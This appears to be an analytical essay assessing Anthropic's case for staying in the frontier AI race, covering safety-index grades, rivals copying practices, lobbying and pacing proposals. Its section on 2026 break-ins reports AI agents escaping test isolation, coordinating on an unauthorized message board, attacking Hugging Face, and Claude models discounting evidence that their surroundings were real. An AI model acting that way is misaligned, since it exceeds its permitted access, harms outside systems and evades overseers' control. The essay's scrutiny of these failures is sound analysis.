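A longer delay would be a better test, particularly if Anthropic announced in advance how long it would last and what conditions would end it. When the current delay ends depends on Anthropic's own safety work, whereas under Irving's proposal the company would resume if nobody else paused. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, its rivals will by then have had over a month to change their plans.

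## Whether careful AI companies behave better and whether they speed up the race

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest public comparison for judging how much less careful another company would be in Anthropic's place at the frontier. The institute, an American nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded nine companies in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades.

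### How wide the conduct gap is

The table gives each company's overall score and its grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI, and its research on the problem.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
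| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first in the index, about one step on the letter scale above OpenAI (the difference between a C+ and a C, for example) and two whole letters above xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same poor grade for existential safety, the area closest to the catastrophe that Anthropic gives as its reason for staying. So the index gives little support to Anthropic's case if OpenAI would lead in its place, and rather more if xAI would.

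The grades are mixed evidence for the China version of the replacement claim. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. But all three Chinese companies scored far below the three American leaders, which they would have to overtake.

The experts mostly graded what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. A company that writes a lot about safety will outscore an equally careful one that writes little. One indicator was whether a company returned the institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't do. Another was whether it had endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. The experts also chose their own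 weightings, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

The grades don't measure how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether a company with a C is half as likely to cause one as a company with a D, or just as likely.

CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, nevertheless calls its models "obviously" less prone than OpenAI's to everyday kinds of misalignment. This is stronger evidence coming from a critic than it would be from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, one of the few people who have seen both companies from the inside, did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said, "Neither company is acting responsibly." But he was judging them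 against what he thinks the danger requires, and both could fail that standard without being equally dangerous.

### The break-ins of 2026

The index's grades don't reflect evidence from after 3 June 2026. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

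Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

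OpenAI's incident was the most severe, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns against concluding from this that Anthropic is more careful. He thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack "partly" through luck, and says the problem is not about one company.

Counting incidents is no better, because nobody outside the companies knows how many risky tests each one runs. If one company runs 10,000 and has four break-ins, and another runs 1,000 and has one, the second company's rate is two and a half times as high. A company also has to look through its records to find a break-in, so one that has disclosed nothing may be careful or may not have looked.

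The break-ins are better evidence of how careful the companies are in absolute terms. Four of the leading developers, including the one with the best safety grades, failed to keep their models inside a test. The replacement claim depends on the careful company being substantially safer than its rivals, which is harder to believe when they all share a basic failure.

Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If so, part of the difference in companies' conduct comes from their positions in the race. A careful company under enough pressure will lower its safety standards, just as private equity owners used more toxic chemicals in their oil wells where they didn't expect regulation.

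### What rivals copied

Amodei responds to the narrow gap between Anthropic's conduct and its rivals' by arguing that Anthropic has made them more careful too. As evidence, he writes that he asks recruits to tell other companies which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

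A rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei names no examples. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them, which would mislead rivals about what attracts recruits. Still, CA23 also says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

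Safety frameworks are the best candidate for a practice that other companies copied from Anthropic. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But METR had been promoting such policies across the industry, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Rivals might have written something similar without Anthropic, though perhaps later and in less detail. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller 2026 versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

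Companies can also copy a retreat. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't fit that charge well. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, after Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made their measures depend on other companies, in February and April 2025. If rivals copied anything, it was the footnote Anthropic added in October 2024. Anthropic's later decision could still make it harder for anyone to restore a firm promise.

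In a more recent case, Anthropic committed in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic, though the White House accord that companies signed in late September also encouraged embedding evaluators.

In the clearest case, however, Anthropic followed the example of OpenAI, the company its founders left because they distrusted it. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted this would show competitors where the company stood. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own record, and Kaplan (2026) wrote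 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind".

### Who sped up whom

Anthropic may also have made its rivals faster. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team there until about August 2026, argues that it did in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He says Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. He adds that it helped Chinese developers through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

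Coding tools may be the strongest example of a careful company speeding up the race. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that coding agents are driving the acceleration of AI research, and that Anthropic's Claude Code was the almost undisputed leader. But OpenAI and Google were developing coding agents too, so Anthropic is responsible only for making them arrive sooner, and nobody has measured by how many months.

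Progress became faster in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, based on an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

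Even so, these figures don't show whether either company sped up the other. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both makes it 100% faster.

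A rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a method OpenAI had found first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, roughly when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. A pseudonymous comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, points out that this earlier acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so the same method may simply have reached Anthropic later, in which case OpenAI sped up Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that some of the recent progress came from such methods making improvement easier, though he gives AI assistance more of the credit.

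The timing at OpenAI is just as ambiguous. Its models' loss began falling faster in about February 2026, soon after Anthropic was widely thought to have pulled ahead. Fear of Anthropic could explain the change, but so could new chips, better algorithms or OpenAI's own coding agents. Training a model also takes months of preparation, so OpenAI must have made many of the decisions behind its early 2026 models during 2025. Isolating Anthropic's effect would require knowing how fast OpenAI would have moved without it.

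The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still draw others towards safer practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to do so from second place, which would presumably speed up the race less.

The formula for a single catastrophe shows why Anthropic's case depends so much on rivals copying its example. Suppose Anthropic has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk of catastrophe is only two percentage points lower when it leads than when a rival does. Its greater care then reduces the total risk by 0.6 points, and even a small acceleration of the race would cancel that. But if its example also lowered the risk under every rival by one point, the total risk would fall by another 0.7 points, because rivals lead 70% of the time. When Anthropic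 is only slightly safer than its rivals, most of the benefit of staying would come from changing what they do.

However, only what rivals would copy in future counts in favour of a careful company staying in the race. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its rivals would still have the safety frameworks and published research they have already adopted.

### What the companies asked of lawmakers

A company that fears careless rivals should want rules that bind those rivals. Of the three leaders, Anthropic has the best record on state bills, though in 2024 it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025.

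The index's experts found Anthropic's dealings with lawmakers generally positive. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that has fought state AI rules. They called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between what its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about risk and how Google behaves politically. The Future of Life Institute has its own view of which laws are good, but a company's opposition to a bill is on the public record, unlike its safety culture.

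On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

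In November Amodei took a firmer position in public. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes both passages and agrees with them. Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress.

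Perhaps the October draft was badly worded, or perhaps Anthropic asked for less in private than its chief executive did in public. A bill written for legislators is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay, just as Philip Morris International's leaked lobbying plans were more revealing than its open letters. The next draft should show which explanation is right. But even the leaked draft would have imposed binding rules on Anthropic, and few tobacco companies ever drafted a law to restrict their main product.

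### Calls to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but this committed them to little. The Future of Life Institute objected that each call would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped together on identical and verifiable terms. None of the calls specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company would insist on a joint stop if it believed the replacement claim, but also if it expected the conditions never to be met.

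In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, who holds a similar post at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but it doesn't commit anyone to using them. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

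One part of the replacement claim is that rivals don't understand the danger. The statement makes this harder to argue, because the rivals' chief scientists signed it too. Those scientists may still be unable to control what their companies do.

The calls in September went further, particularly Amodei's. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a real reversal. Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature, but he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems were now helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He conceded that however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

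Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's findings with Amodei's essay. The contrast is fair but proves less than it seems to, because Amodei was asking for everyone to slow down together, and METR studied Anthropic between August and October, so much of the acceleration came before the essay. Both a sincere believer in the replacement claim and someone who only wanted to win would keep going until others agreed to stop.

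A company's sacrifices are more informative. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work, and OpenAI has disclosed its loss data. Google has less evidence of sacrifice beyond what Hassabis has said. But Anthropic also reversed a plan to drop zero data retention, an option that lets business customers leave no stored record of their use. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a safety policy that gave way to competition.

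Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy is harder to classify, because any company with trade secrets might do the same, whether or not it worried about careless rivals.

### A reason to keep distrusting rivals

Zarkesh's main argument is about the last test of sincerity, whether a company judges its rivals fairly. Anthropic justifies advancing frontier AI largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because its own acceleration would be harder to defend if it came to see them as more responsible.

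He thinks the same incentive affects individuals. People who joined Anthropic for altruistic reasons find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and they have to consider it if they think better of a rival. Zarkesh says he didn't recognise how motivated his own reasoning was until he left and talked to people at other companies.

He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises the company's safety research, its work with politicians and its recent sacrifices, including the delayed training run. But he complains that it sets a very high bar for any decision that might cause it to fall behind, and that its attitude to competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

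Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be partly deserved, even if Anthropic has a motive for it. Zarkesh's argument is a reason to discount Anthropic's opinion of its rivals and to rely more on outside evaluators. It also applies to OpenAI, whose founders cited their distrust of Google to justify starting the company.

Benton describes the same situation without accusing anyone of bias. He writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because they expect less scrupulous people to replace them if they quit, but may be helping to cause enormous harm if they stay. He left to join METR, where he can work on the problem without helping any company build AI. Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh all chose to leave, so they are probably more critical than the average employee, but those who stayed have at least as strong a reason to think well of the company.

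Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to train models past a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI better. Zarkesh called OpenAI's loss data an olive branch, and worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any method of slowing down that made it lose its position.

Anthropic has not answered Zarkesh directly, but Kaplan's article is the closest it has come to a reply. Kaplan calls the disclosure valuable, says he is eager to work on shared measures, and lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's concerns. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better training methods. Lorica supports the first concern with two OpenAI models,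 GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

These objections have merit, and Anthropic is not alone in raising them. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work for none of the companies, conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that the limit would be good but not as good as other proposals, partly because developers could game it.

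But Zarkesh expected the objections to be reasonable, so their quality doesn't refute him. Kaplan also made his own proposal, which is a better sign than objections alone. If Anthropic accepted an imperfect limit that hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI, that would be stronger evidence against Zarkesh.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. Chatbot subscribers sued four of them in September, alleging collusion. Zarkesh suggests, more mildly, that OpenAI may think a limit based on loss would suit its competitive position.

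Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on what the rule limits. Suppose one company scores 150 on a capability index and another scores 145. If a rule stops everyone at 155, the leader gets there first but loses its advantage once the other company catches up. If a rule lets everyone improve by 10 points a year, the leader keeps its five-point advantage for as long as the rule lasts. Expensive audits also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers.

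Pachocki's limit is of the first kind, so it would first restrict whichever company had the lowest loss. The speed limits Amodei wants could be closer to the second kind, depending on how legislators write them. The suspicion is therefore a stronger objection to some proposals than to others.

Some supporters of pacing have little to gain from keeping AI companies in their current order. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include senior researchers at Meta and Thinking Machines, and Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. All three companies are behind the leaders. Benton, who no longer works for a frontier company, thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He also points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk antitrust liability, so a law would work better than a private agreement.

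A leading AI company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer, just as Philip Morris International could profit from a cigarette ban that exempted heated tobacco. Legislators can reduce that profit by limiting capability rather than speed, and by having the government pay for smaller developers' audits. If a leading company also supported those changes, it would be hard to accuse the company of only protecting its lead.
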